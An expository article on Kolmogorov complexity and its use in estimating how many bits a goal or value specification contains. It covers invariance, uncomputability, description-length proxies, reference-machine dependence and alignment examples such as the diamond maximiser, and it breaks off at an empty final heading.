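# Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of how much information a goal or value specification contains

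## What Kolmogorov complexity measures

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Mathematicians introduced it in the 1960s to measure how much information a single object contains, and it is now standard in theoretical computer science and statistics. Writers on ethics and on AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue) have used it to ask how long a complete description of a goal must be. A complete description settles every case without relying on the reader's good sense. A thermostat's goal fits in a line of code. Writers disagree about whether a description of everything people care about would fit in a page or need something closer to the size of a library. They need to define what to count, because they disagree about a number of bits.

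### The definition

A bit is one choice between two symbols, 0 and 1. Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, illustrates the unit with the alphabet: there are 32 different strings of five bits, enough to give each of the 26 Latin letters a string of its own, so five bits suffice for a letter. A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. A universal machine is one that can imitate every other machine once it has a description of that machine. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would qualify, and so does any general-purpose programming language, such as Java or LISP. Fix one universal machine, U, and call it the reference machine. Then:

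K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p such that U reads p, outputs x and halts.

Kolmogorov complexity restricts descriptions to programs because descriptions in ordinary language can lead to paradox. Consider "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words". This phrase has thirteen words, so if it picks out a number at all, it describes in fewer than twenty words a number that cannot be described that briefly. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, use this old paradox to explain why the theory admits only descriptions that a person or a machine could in principle carry out step by step. The restriction also matters for goals. "Do whatever is best" is a short sentence, but no machine can execute it until something else supplies the meaning of "best", and the bits that supply that meaning must be counted as part of the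 goal's description.

Programs must also be self-delimiting: no program may be the beginning of another, so that the machine can detect from the bits alone where a program stops. The code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition. For example, 0111100 can only be split into 0, 111, 10 and 0. The code words 0, 00 and 000 don't, because 0000 could be 00 followed by 00, or four separate 0s. Self-delimiting programs can be joined end to end without a separator, and their lengths can be turned into probabilities.

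The condition makes programs only slightly longer. A program that prints a string of n bits must first specify n, which takes about 2 log n bits by a standard method (logarithms here are to base 2). For a string of a million bits, that adds roughly 40 bits. Every string therefore has a program not much longer than itself, and the interesting cases are strings that have a much shorter one.

### Three strings of a million bits

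Three strings are each a million binary digits long. The first alternates zeros and ones, the second is the first million binary digits of π, and the third records a million tosses of a fair coin.

A very short program can produce the alternating string by printing "01" half a million times. Only the number of repetitions depends on the string's length, and it takes about 30 bits to write in a self-delimiting code. A round number can take fewer bits, since the program may compute it as a power of ten. The program for the digits of π is nearly as short. It consists of a fixed-size routine that generates the digits and about 30 bits that specify when to stop. With overwhelming probability, the shortest program for the coin tosses is about as long as the string itself and essentially just contains the string and prints it. The coin tosses and the digits of π look much the same, so a string's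 appearance is an unreliable guide to its complexity.

Claude Shannon's older measure of information, the entropy that he defined in 1948, treats these strings differently. Entropy belongs to a source, that is, to a probability distribution over possible messages. If message x has probability P(x), the entropy of the source is

H(P) = the sum over all x of P(x) · log(1/P(x)),

and this is, to within one bit, the average length of a message under the best code for that source. A source that tosses a fair coin a million times has an entropy of a million bits. Since all its possible strings are equally likely, the best code spends a million bits on each of them, the alternating string included. K attends to the individual string and ignores where it came from.

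Entropy can also be much lower than Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even though both messages can have arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity. For example, one bit is enough to tell someone which of two encyclopaedias to open, provided they already have both.

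In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, Kolmogorov (1968) asked what it could mean to speak of the information in *War and Peace* if one first had to place the novel in a set of "possible novels" and assign probabilities to them. A person's values raise the same difficulty, because they are a single object with no agreed probability distribution from which they were drawn. Kolmogorov complexity suits them better than Shannon entropy because it doesn't require such a distribution.

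On average, however, K is close to entropy. For any distribution P that a program can compute, the expected value of K(x) is at least H(P) and exceeds it by at most K(P) plus a constant, where K(P) is the length of the shortest program for the distribution. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, and a record of a million tosses will almost always have a complexity of about 470,000 bits. The gap is large only when the distribution is itself complicated, for instance when it puts all its probability on one long, patternless string. Entropy is then zero, but K(x) is large because describing the distribution requires describing the string.

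### Most strings have no short program

Coin tosses almost always yield a string without a short program, because there are far more possible strings than short programs. There is one program of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on up to 2^(m−1) of length m−1, for a total of 2^m − 1 possible programs shorter than m bits. Each outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^m strings have a complexity below m.

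There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than 2^(n−k) of the 2^n strings of n bits have a program that short. That is less than 1 in 2^k. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be compressed by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty, however long the strings are.

The argument holds for every code in which each code word stands for only one thing, so it doesn't depend on the machine or even on computing. A new language can give short names to some objects that lacked them, but the number of short names is limited.

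The bound limits how many strings have a short program, but it doesn't identify which ones. Nearly all million-bit strings are incompressible, yet a short program can generate the first million bits of π. The bound alone therefore can't show that a particular goal has no short description.

### Changing the reference machine

K depends on the choice of U, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines, with complexities K₁ and K₂, there is a constant C such that, for every x,

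|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C.

To prove this, let p be the shortest program for x on the second machine. Because the first machine is universal, it can run an interpreter, which is a program that runs programs written for the second machine. The interpreter followed by p is then a program for the first machine that outputs x, so K₁(x) is at most K₂(x) plus the length of the interpreter. An interpreter that runs the first machine's programs on the second machine gives the same bound with K₁ and K₂ swapped, and C is the length of the longer interpreter.

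The interpreter is the same for every x, so the constant C does not depend on x. As strings get longer, the choice of language matters less relative to their length. When n is large, a short program can print the first n digits of π in any language, but printing a record of n coin tosses almost always takes a long one.

A similar argument covers description methods that are not universal. Any method that a machine can decode gives descriptions shorter than the reference machine's by at most a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore treat K as close to an absolute measure of the information in an object. They caution, however, that the theory is about growing strings, and that a bare statement that one object has complexity b is "not very meaningful". This caution applies to statements about the complexity of a particular goal. The theorem does not give the size of C, and no program can compute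 K(x) for every x, so a figure in bits always needs a stated language and is usually only an upper bound.

### What the recipient already has

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine also receives y, which doesn't count toward that length. Similarly, instructions can be shorter for a colleague than for a stranger because the colleague already knows some of what they would contain. If y is empty, K(x|y) equals K(x). Kolmogorov took the conditional quantity, which he called relative complexity, as basic and obtained the unconditional one as a special case.

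The two quantities obey an inequality that does much of the work in practical estimates:

K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x|y) + c.

This holds because a fixed instruction, the shortest program for y, and the shortest program that turns y into x, joined in that order, form a program for x. The instruction makes the machine run the program for y and pass its output to the program that follows, and c is the length of that instruction. Because the programs are self-delimiting, the machine can detect where one ends and the next begins.

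Suppose y is the record of a million coin tosses and x is the same record with one toss reversed. Each has a complexity of about a million bits. But someone who already has y can produce x from just the position of the changed toss, which takes 20 bits, and a short instruction to reverse it.

The conditional complexity of one goal given another measures how much must be added to a description of the second to get the first, not how differently the two goals would make an agent behave. For example, let y be a program that scores finished chess games for a player who wants to win, and let x be a program that scores them for a player who wants to lose. Program y has to contain a good part of the rules of chess, but turning y into x takes only a minus sign.

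The inequality gives an upper bound on the complexity of x, but no lower bound. If x is a million zeros and y is a million coin tosses, the right-hand side is about a million bits, while K(x) is a few dozen bits plus a constant. So if we bound a goal's description length by describing something larger from which the goal could be extracted, we show that the goal needs at most that many bits, but it may need far fewer.

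The information that y carries about x is the amount by which K(x) falls when y is given. Kolmogorov gives the example of a map, which conveys much about a region even though the fine structure of its paper and ink is unrelated to the fine structure of the ground. He also reports that a Russian text required only to use dictionary words and be grammatical has about 1.9 bits of freedom per character. At Moscow State University, people used their knowledge of the language, style and subject to guess how literary texts continued, and their guesses gave upper estimates between 0.9 and 1.4 bits per character. These estimates are upper bounds on a conditional complexity, and they already show that prior knowledge supplies a large share of the description.

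### From strings to goals

A goal is a rule that covers many situations, so it is more natural to treat it as a function than as a string. The simplest case is a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. The definition of K extends to functions with little change. Grünwald and Vitányi define the complexity K(f) of a function f as the length of the shortest program that computes f(x), to any requested precision, for every input x, including inputs that nobody had in mind when writing the program. The length of the input does not count toward K(f).

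A function can have a short program even if its table of values is enormous. The function that counts the ones in a million-bit string would need a table with 2^1,000,000 rows, but a programmer can write it in one line. Most functions have no program much shorter than their table, because the counting bound applies to functions as it does to strings. Suppose a world has about a billion possible outcomes, each with a thirty-bit label, and a goal sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable. Each such goal is a table of about a billion bits. By the counting bound, more than 999 in every thousand of these goals have no program more than ten bits shorter than the table, apart from a small constant. Any goal that a person could state in a page is therefore very unusual. Real-world outcomes take far more than thirty bits to describe, so goals that short would be even rarer among the possible goals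 for the real world. But people do not pick their values at random from all possible goals, so the rarity of simple goals does not settle whether human values are simple.

K(f) also differs from the size of whatever stores the function. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, apply the definition to the functions that neural networks compute. They note that work on compressing trained networks has often found the true complexity to be much smaller than the parameter count suggests. The size of a network, brain or legal code that embodies a goal sets an upper limit on the goal's complexity, but the actual complexity may be well below that limit.

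### A prior that favours short programs

The lengths of self-delimiting programs can be converted into probabilities because the sum of 2^(−length) over all such programs never exceeds one, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. (For the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.) One can therefore give each object x the weight 2^(−K(x)) and treat the weights as probabilities, although their total is slightly less than one. This assignment is the simplicity prior, where a prior is a probability distribution held before seeing the evidence. Each additional bit of description halves the weight, so a 100-bit hypothesis starts out 1,024 times as probable as a 110-bit hypothesis. If both account equally well for everything observed, the ratio does not change.

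If coin tosses supply the bits of the reference machine's program, a particular program of l bits has probability 2^(−l) of coming up. The chance that the machine outputs x is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs for x. Solomonoff, in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this chance the algorithmic probability of x and approximates it as 2^(−K(x)). Including the longer programs as well as the shortest changes the sum by no more than a constant factor. The algorithmic probability of the alternating string of a million bits is around one in a billion, up to a constant factor, and that of a typical record of a million coin tosses is about 2^(−1,000,000).

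The case for using such a prior rests partly on a theorem that Grünwald and Vitányi count among the theory's major achievements. For any probability distribution f that a program can compute, the simplicity prior gives every outcome x at least f(x) divided by 2^(K(f)+c), where c is a constant. Someone who uses the simplicity prior in place of an unknown true distribution of this kind will therefore never underestimate an outcome's probability by more than a fixed factor, which is modest when the true distribution is simple.

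The invariance theorem does not remove the dependence on the reference machine, and this dependence is easy to underestimate here because an additive constant in length becomes a multiplicative constant in probability. If a change of language shortens one hypothesis by ten bits and leaves another's length unchanged, the odds between them change by a factor of about a thousand. Enough data will eventually outweigh such a factor, but with little data, or with hypotheses that no data could tell apart, the choice of language may determine which hypothesis is favored.

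### Origins

The subject began with the prior. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, sought a general method of prediction, and one of the paper's four models assigns prior probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce them. The paper proves little and treats the dependence on the machine informally. Kolmogorov, whose article first appeared in Russian in 1965, came to the same quantity from information theory. He reviewed the approach that counts possible messages and the approach that assigns them probabilities, and doubted that either could make sense of the information in a novel or in the heredity of a cockroach. He proposed program length instead, with the invariance theorem as his "fundamental theorem". Gregory Chaitin reached the idea independently and published in 1966. Kolmogorov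 also noted that the measure has the drawback of ignoring how hard a program is to run. Some objects have very short programs that would produce them only after a computation of "thoroughly unreal duration", and a goal could likewise be brief to state but impossible for anyone to evaluate in time to act on it.

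## What can be computed, and how much the choice of language matters

No program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity. The proof adapts the paradox about the least number that has no description under twenty words. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, notes that the same paradox, restated for programs, also yields a proof that mathematics is incomplete. This incompleteness limits anyone's ability to prove large lower bounds on the complexity of a goal, though upper bounds remain easy to prove.

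### Why no program computes K

Suppose that somebody had a program C, c bits long, that returned K(x) for every string x. They could use it to write another program, B, with a number L built in:

1. B lists all strings, shortest first.
2. It uses C to find the complexity of each one.
3. It prints the first string whose complexity is greater than L, and halts.

Such a string exists, because only finitely many programs have L bits or fewer. Call it x. Apart from C, program B contains only the number L, which takes about 2 log L bits, and some fixed instructions of d bits. B outputs x, so

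K(x) ≤ c + d + 2 log L.

But B printed x because K(x) > L. Both statements can hold only if L is smaller than c + d + 2 log L, which is false once L is large enough. For example, if c + d is 10,000 bits and L is a million, B would be about 10,040 bits long and would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so C cannot exist.

### Approaching K from above

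A machine can still approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel. In round t, it runs each of the first t programs for t steps, a schedule called dovetailing. This way, a program that never halts doesn't block the others, and every program that halts eventually gets the steps it needs. The machine records the length of the shortest program so far that has output x. This length never rises, and once the program that simply prints x has finished, it is never much above the length of x.

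After some finite number of rounds the recorded length equals K(x), but nobody can tell in general when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running might yet halt with output x. Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide which programs will halt. The number of candidates is also a practical obstacle, since there are about 10^30 bit strings shorter than 100 bits.

### Chaitin's theorem

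Gregory Chaitin showed that proof, like search, cannot in general establish a lower bound on K(x). A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules from which a program can derive every theorem. If such a system is consistent and strong enough to reason about programs, then there is a constant c such that, for every L above c, the system cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any string x.

The proof is similar to the one above. Suppose a program of s bits derives the system's theorems one after another. Extend it to stop at the first theorem of the form "K(x) > L" and print that x. The extended program has about s + 2 log L bits plus a constant. If L is larger than this and the program halts, then it is a program for x shorter than L bits, so the theorem it found is false. The system could also confirm this by checking the program's run step by step, so it would prove a contradiction. A consistent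 system therefore never proves such a theorem.

The constant is only a little larger than s. The axioms and rules of standard set theory, which suffice for nearly all of ordinary mathematics, fit on a page or two, so the limit for that system is probably some thousands of bits. The counting argument proves that almost all million-bit strings have a complexity near a million, but set theory cannot prove this of any particular one. Proving a large lower bound takes axioms that already contain about that much information. For example, someone could toss a coin a million times and adopt "K(x) > 900,000" as a new axiom for the resulting string x. The axiom would almost certainly be true, but it would include x itself, which would push s past 900,000.

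Anyone who writes a program that specifies a goal has proved an upper bound on the goal's complexity, which is the length of the program. But nobody will prove that a particular goal needs a million bits, at least not from axioms of ordinary length. People who believe that human values have no short description must therefore rely on other evidence, such as how the values arose or the repeated failure of attempts to shorten them.

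### Substitutes that a computer can evaluate

File compressors are the easiest substitute to use. A compressor such as gzip exploits a few kinds of regularity, mainly repeated passages and symbols that occur more often than others. The decompressor and the compressed file together are a program for the original, so their combined length is an upper bound on K, and it takes seconds to obtain. The bound can be loose, and even a file that won't compress may have a very short program. John Tromp designed binary lambda calculus, a tiny programming language, to give K a concrete definition. His *Binary Lambda Calculus* presents a 55-bit program that outputs 65,536 ones, while gzip needs 344 bits to describe the same output, even without counting its decompressor. The gap is much larger for a million binary digits of π, because gzip cannot detect the formula behind them and leaves the file about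 as long as it was.

Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, addresses a different problem. Most data mix a pattern with accidents, and K counts the bits for both together. The method separates them. Shaw and colleagues explain one version, the two-part code, as a message from a sender to a receiver. The sender first transmits a model h and then the data, encoded with the help of that model. The cost is

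total bits = −log α(h) − log p(data | h),

where α(h) is a prior probability that sender and receiver have agreed on for each model, and p(data | h) is the probability that the model gives to the data. The method picks the model with the lowest total.

There are several ways to describe a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The model "fair coin" takes almost no bits to state but leaves a million bits of data to send. A model that contains the whole record takes about a million bits and leaves nothing to send. The model "heads with probability 0.9" takes perhaps 20 bits to state and leaves about 470,000, so the total is less than half as long as with either of the others. The 20 bits describe the coin, and the remaining bits record chance outcomes. The same distinction matters for a record of people's preferences, where a researcher could treat the value specification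 as the model and count slips and moods as part of the data.

Once the models and the prior are fixed, a computer can calculate the total for each model. But the result depends on the prior, which someone has to choose. Shaw and colleagues reduce this dependence by defining universal codes, in which the length of a model's description equals the Kolmogorov complexity of the function it computes, up to a constant. A universal code compresses any dataset at least as well as any other two-part code, again up to a constant. However, its minimum can't be computed, for the same reason as before.

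Limiting the running time makes the problem computable again. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds a charge for time:

Kt(x) is the smallest value of (length of p in bits + log of the number of steps p takes) over all programs p that output x.

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to a program's score. A 100-bit program that runs for 2^60 steps, about a billion billion, scores 160. To test whether Kt(x) is at most b, a machine runs each n-bit program for at most 2^(b−n) steps, which takes about 2^b steps in total. This search always ends, so lower bounds on Kt are provable, but only small ones are practical to prove. Showing that Kt(x) exceeds 40 takes around a trillion steps, while showing that it exceeds 100 takes around 10^30.

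Shaw and colleagues limit the resources a program can use instead of penalizing their use. Their resource-bounded complexity counts only programs that halt within a set number of steps and use no more than a set amount of memory. As the limits rise, this complexity falls towards K, up to a constant. It suits goals better than K does, because an agent can't use a specification that takes longer to evaluate than the agent has to act.

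They also show that large enough transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can emulate any program within such limits. In principle, a training procedure could therefore minimise something close to program length. In one experiment they trained small transformers to decide whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. Ordinary training from random starting weights, with description length as part of the objective, produced a network whose weights took about 2.8 million bits to describe. It made no errors on the training data but got only 60 per cent right on test strings outside the range of its training. A solution the researchers built by hand made no errors on either set, and its weights took about 870 bits under the same code. Training had missed a description more than three thousand times shorter, so a large figure from a trained network may reflect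 the limits of the search more than the complexity of the task.

### How large the constant is

All these guarantees hold only up to the additive constant of the invariance theorem, which is the length of an interpreter. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, gives a 210-bit interpreter for binary lambda calculus, written in that language. He compares it with the universal Turing machine from a popular book by Roger Penrose, which takes 5,495 bits to encode. The IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, lists a C version of Tromp's machine at 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits. The lengths below also cover combinatory logic, a relative of the lambda calculus that has no variables, and Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions.

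| Interpreter for | Written in | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 124 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 210 |
| Combinatory logic | Itself | 263 |
| Brainfuck | Binary lambda calculus (byte version) | 829 |
| Brainfuck | Itself | 1,269 |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 |
| Turing machines (Penrose) | Itself | 5,495 |

Even the largest of these is under 700 bytes, or about a hundred words of plain English text. According to Tromp, Levin wanted natural measures of complexity to differ by a few hundred bits at most, and the smaller languages come close to that.

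A few hundred bits is still a lot when the object is simple. A 167-bit program in binary lambda calculus generates the endless sequence that marks which whole numbers are prime. A general rule says that, up to a constant, a pair of objects needs no more bits than the first object plus the second given a shortest program for the first. In Tromp's version, that constant is 657 bits. For an object as simple as the primes, the constant is larger than the quantity the rule is supposed to bound.

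The languages in the table also have almost nothing built in. An everyday programming language comes with libraries for things such as dates, geometry and games, and its interpreter and libraries can run to many megabytes. If one of those libraries contains the rules of chess, a goal about chess has a short description in that language because the library already contains most of the information needed. Small constants therefore depend on the languages being small, and no theorem guarantees them for every language people might choose.

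### Rigged machines

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) gives an artificial example of how much the choice of language can matter. It takes an ordinary universal computer and a string s of a million random bits, then defines a second computer. If the second computer's input is 0, it prints s. If its input begins with 1, it drops the 1 and behaves like the ordinary computer. The second computer is also universal, and it can run every program of the ordinary computer with one extra bit added, but its program for s is only one bit long.

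Most people would call the second, rigged computer unnatural, and Müller tried to give that judgement a mathematical meaning. He proposed that unnatural computers are hard to emulate. The rigged computer starts emulating the ordinary one as soon as it reads a 1, whereas the ordinary computer can emulate the rigged one only after reading all of s. He therefore considered a random walk among universal computers, in which each step feeds the current computer a random bit and moves to the computer it then emulates. If the walk spent a stable long-run share of its time at each computer, those shares would measure naturalness without any prior choice of language.

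He proved that no such shares exist for the set of all universal computers. In one sequence of computers, each turns into a slightly modified copy of itself with a probability that rises quickly towards one along the sequence. A walk that enters the sequence has more than a one in four chance of following it forever. Some restricted sets of computers do have stable shares, but someone has to choose the set, and relabelling the outputs of any such set gives another that could equally be called natural.

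Müller concludes from the relabelling that every attempt to remove the constant must fail. He proves this for his own method and argues it informally, though persuasively, for the others. His example is a box of gas, whose state one can write down with either the positions or the velocities first. Real-world outcomes have no single correct encoding either, so the complexity of a goal defined over them is ambiguous in the same way. But relabelling can add no more to a complexity than the length of the program that converts one set of labels into the other, plus a constant. Swapping positions and velocities takes a short program, while a conversion that makes a random million-bit string look simple takes a program of about a million bits.

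Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of language can do harm even when the interpreter is short. They study Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which gives every computable environment a weight that falls with its complexity and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Changing the reference machine changes the number of errors in pure prediction only by a constant, but they show that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI.

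Their main construction starts from any computable policy, such as "do nothing". They add an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. A reference machine can be rigged to give this environment about half of the total weight. The agent then follows the policy as long as it expects a reward above some small threshold ε, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because it never departs from the policy, it never sees evidence against the threatened penalty, so experience doesn't correct the prior. If ε is 0.001, the rigged machine needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. If the policy is simple, the ordinary machine also needs only a short interpreter to run the rigged machine's programs.

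One could require a reference machine to have a short interpreter on some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Making the agent explore more helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts on it for a while. But exploration helps by gathering evidence, and no evidence can distinguish two value specifications that agree on every observable case. Results about inferring a person's reward function from behaviour by preferring short explanations therefore refer to "reasonable" languages.

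### Whether complexity belongs only to the notation

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, goes further, arguing that simplicity is a property of form, whereas how well a rule carries over to new cases depends on its function. In his formal model, the world has a set of possible states, and a fact is the set of states in which it holds. A language has words for some facts, and the complexity of a rule is the number of words in the shortest statement of it. Suppose there are four states, and a language has one word for "1, 2 or 4" and another for "1, 3 or 4". Saying that the state is 1 or 4 takes both words, but it would take only one in a language with a word for "1 or 4". If a language has a word for every fact, every rule takes one word, so all rules are equally simple.

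The proof is sound, but it measures length in words rather than in bits, the unit of K. Four states allow sixteen facts, so a language with an equally long word for each fact needs four bits per word. A billion states allow 2^1,000,000,000 facts, and by the counting bound nearly all of their words must be close to a billion bits long. Such a language makes all goals equally complex by making each as long as a complete table of cases. Any language that gives some goals short names must give most others long ones, so Bennett's result does not show that a goal's length in bits is an illusion.

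His argument is stronger on the question of which goals get short names. The mathematics doesn't settle that, as Müller's relabelling also shows. Bennett answers that languages with a limited vocabulary tend to come from processes such as natural selection, which favour short forms for the most versatile rules. If that is right, simplicity predicts success in practice because the vocabulary was already adapted to the tasks. The length of a goal's description in a human language would then partly reflect what speakers of that language have often needed to talk about, and the description might be much longer or shorter in the language of a machine with a different history.

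### When the constant decides the answer

By the invariance theorem, if interpreters between two languages take a bits in one direction and b bits in the other, switching languages changes the difference between two complexities by at most a + b bits. If both interpreters are under 6,000 bits, as they plausibly are between any two of the languages in the table, switching cannot reverse a gap of more than 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. If one specification has a complexity of one megabyte and another has two, the gap is eight million bits, so the choice among small languages doesn't affect which is more complex.

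In practice, people compare upper bounds. If two megabytes is only the length of the shortest program anyone has written for the second goal, a shorter one could eliminate the difference without any change of language. Chaitin's theorem means that nobody can prove that no such program exists. Comparing programs at the scale of megabytes makes the constant negligible, but it doesn't provide the missing lower bound.

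When goals are short, the constant can determine which one counts as simpler. Suppose one goal has a 150-bit program and another a 200-bit program. The simplicity prior then favours the first by a factor of about 10^15. But the 50-bit gap is smaller than every interpreter in the table, and a language designer could reverse it by adding a single instruction that names the second goal. The claim that one of these goals is simpler is therefore meaningful only if there is an independent reason to use the language in which it holds. Finding the same order in several languages that nobody designed to favour either goal is weaker evidence, but still useful.

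The same problem arises in prediction, where one can always choose a reference machine that predicts any desired continuation of a short sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends a partial remedy, which is to put existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the sequence. The machine then works from a long string, and its peculiarities matter less. This protects against accidental bias in the language but not deliberate bias, because someone who knows the whole string in advance can still build a machine that describes it in one bit, as Müller did for his million coin tosses.

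## Deciding what the description has to describe

Once people agree on a language, they can count the bits in a program, but they still have to decide what the program should output. The phrase "the complexity of human values" leaves several questions open. The object could be a list of valued things, a utility function, a policy or a set of judgements, and it could belong to one person or to humanity. The program could contain the goal itself or only a method for finding it. It might need to match the goal exactly or only approximately, and its running time might be limited to a second or allowed to exceed the age of the universe. Two people who agree about everything that humans value can still get figures that differ by a factor of thousands if they answer these questions differently.

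### From a list to a utility function

The moral philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, uses this list to make the complexity of value plausible. The list is under eighty words long, so a program of less than a kilobyte can print it. Such a list has the advantage that people can read it and argue about it, but it settles hardly any cases. It gives no rate of exchange between freedom and security, and it doesn't define the pleasures it includes.

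A ranking of outcomes determines which of any two is preferred. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to order ten outcomes. A program can pick one of them by its number in a standard sequence, which takes log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, plus a fixed routine that turns the number into a ranking. Specifying a ranking this way takes about 8,530 bits for a thousand outcomes and about 18.5 million for a million, not counting the routine.

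A rule can be much shorter than the table. Suppose each outcome comes with scores for five attributes, such as health and fairness. A program could multiply each score by a weight, add the results and sort the outcomes by their totals. That might take 200 bits of instructions and 10 bits for each weight, or 250 bits altogether. The table is shorter for ten outcomes, but the rule is shorter for about sixty or more, because its length doesn't grow with the number of outcomes.

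Few people's preferences would fit such a rule exactly. Someone might rank an outcome low because it depends on a broken promise, even though it scores well on all five attributes. Among a thousand outcomes, each exception adds about 20 bits, 10 to identify the outcome and 10 to give its correct rank. With a hundred exceptions, the whole description takes 2,250 bits, and with a little over four hundred it is as long as the table. But if all the exceptions involve broken promises, a sixth attribute could replace them using a few dozen bits. Whether human values have a short description depends largely on whether the exceptions follow patterns like this.

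A ranking is still not enough for an agent that faces uncertainty. *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* describes a scheme for combining people's rankings. In the discussion, a reader asked how the scheme would choose between the median outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. The author agreed that the rankings would have to cover gambles as well. With a utility function, the agent can compare the median outcome's number with the average of the other two. The extra information takes more bits. At 20 bits per number, a bare table for a thousand outcomes takes 20,000 bits.

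Several methods of training AI systems on human preferences assume that a reward or utility function models those preferences well, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out. If no such function exists for a person, there is no function to measure. When one does exist, its length depends on what it takes as inputs. Leonard Savage's decision theory attaches utilities to "consequences", while Richard Jeffrey's attaches them to ways the world might be. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* warns that Savage's terms make it easy to overlook how complex human values are. If the only consequences are sums of money, "more is better" is a complete utility function and takes only a few bits, because the inputs omit whether the money was earned or stolen.

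### Why "maximise diamond" is not two words long

The weighted rule was given a score for each attribute, but a program that starts from a physical description of the world has to compute those scores. Alignment researchers study this step using the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which involves no ethics.

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, regardless of how many neutrons it has. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, with time measured as in relativity theory. The article leaves the exact definition of a bond to the reader.

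This definition is only a paragraph long because its readers already know some physics and chemistry. A machine that knows neither needs a program that represents the universe, finds the nuclei in that representation, counts their protons and detects the bonds between atoms. The inequality for conditional complexity gives

K(diamond goal) ≤ K(physics) + K(diamond goal | physics) + c.

The familiar definition covers only part of the middle term on the right. According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, researchers chose diamond because its definition seemed crisp, but stating a program for the goal is still a very difficult open problem, even for a machine with unlimited computing power. Part of the difficulty is that the machine may revise its physics. In LessWrong's example, the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic objects and the AI later discovers nuclear physics. The AI's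 new model has protons and neutrons but no basic object called carbon, so the goal needs another rule to connect the old terms to the new ones. The LessWrong text also has "three" carbon neighbours where Arbital has "four", but carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours make graphite.

A capable machine could at least learn physics by observation. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* argues that value-laden concepts differ in this respect. If the boundary of a concept depends on general relativity, a machine that has learned general relativity will find a short definition. But there may be no short definition of "bad side effects", which depends on what people consider bad, even for a machine that knows a great deal about its environment.

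### Actions instead of outcomes

One could score actions instead of whole worlds. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines the utility of an action as how good he would judge it to be after an ideal process of reflection. He suspects this may be easier to define than a utility for worlds, because actions are more immediate than worlds, which are enormous and unfamiliar. But whoever judges the actions has to understand their consequences, so information about how the world works is still needed, now as part of the process of reflection.

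The description could instead cover a person's policy, much of which other people can observe. However, a policy mixes goals with beliefs, habits and mistakes. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every continuation is short, though no computer could finish running it. A program that plays exactly like a particular grandmaster would have to reproduce her memorised openings and her blunders, so it would probably be much longer, even though the goal in both cases is only to win. A policy can also be much simpler than the goal behind it. A prisoner in chains, for example, has almost no choices to make, however complex his goals are. The length of a policy's description is therefore a poor guide to the length of the goal's, and the policy is the right thing to describe mainly when the aim is to imitate a person.

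### One person or everyone

If the description covers only one person's judgements, nobody has to decide how to combine conflicting views, but other people have little reason to accept the result. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a common alternative, in which an AI serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. The specification must then include the rule for aggregating them.

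The choice of rule can affect the length enormously. Suppose a common core plus a thousand bits of personal differences would describe each of eight billion people. An exact average of their utility functions could depend on all of those differences, which total about a terabyte. A rule that kept only what nearly everyone shares might need little more than the core. Humanity's values could therefore be much more complex than one person's or somewhat simpler. The result also depends on how people divide the world into outcomes. In the Berkeley discussion, the same reader pointed out that merging two outcomes that everyone considers identical changes the distances between people's rankings, and therefore the compromise the scheme selects.

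### Stating a goal or saying how to find it

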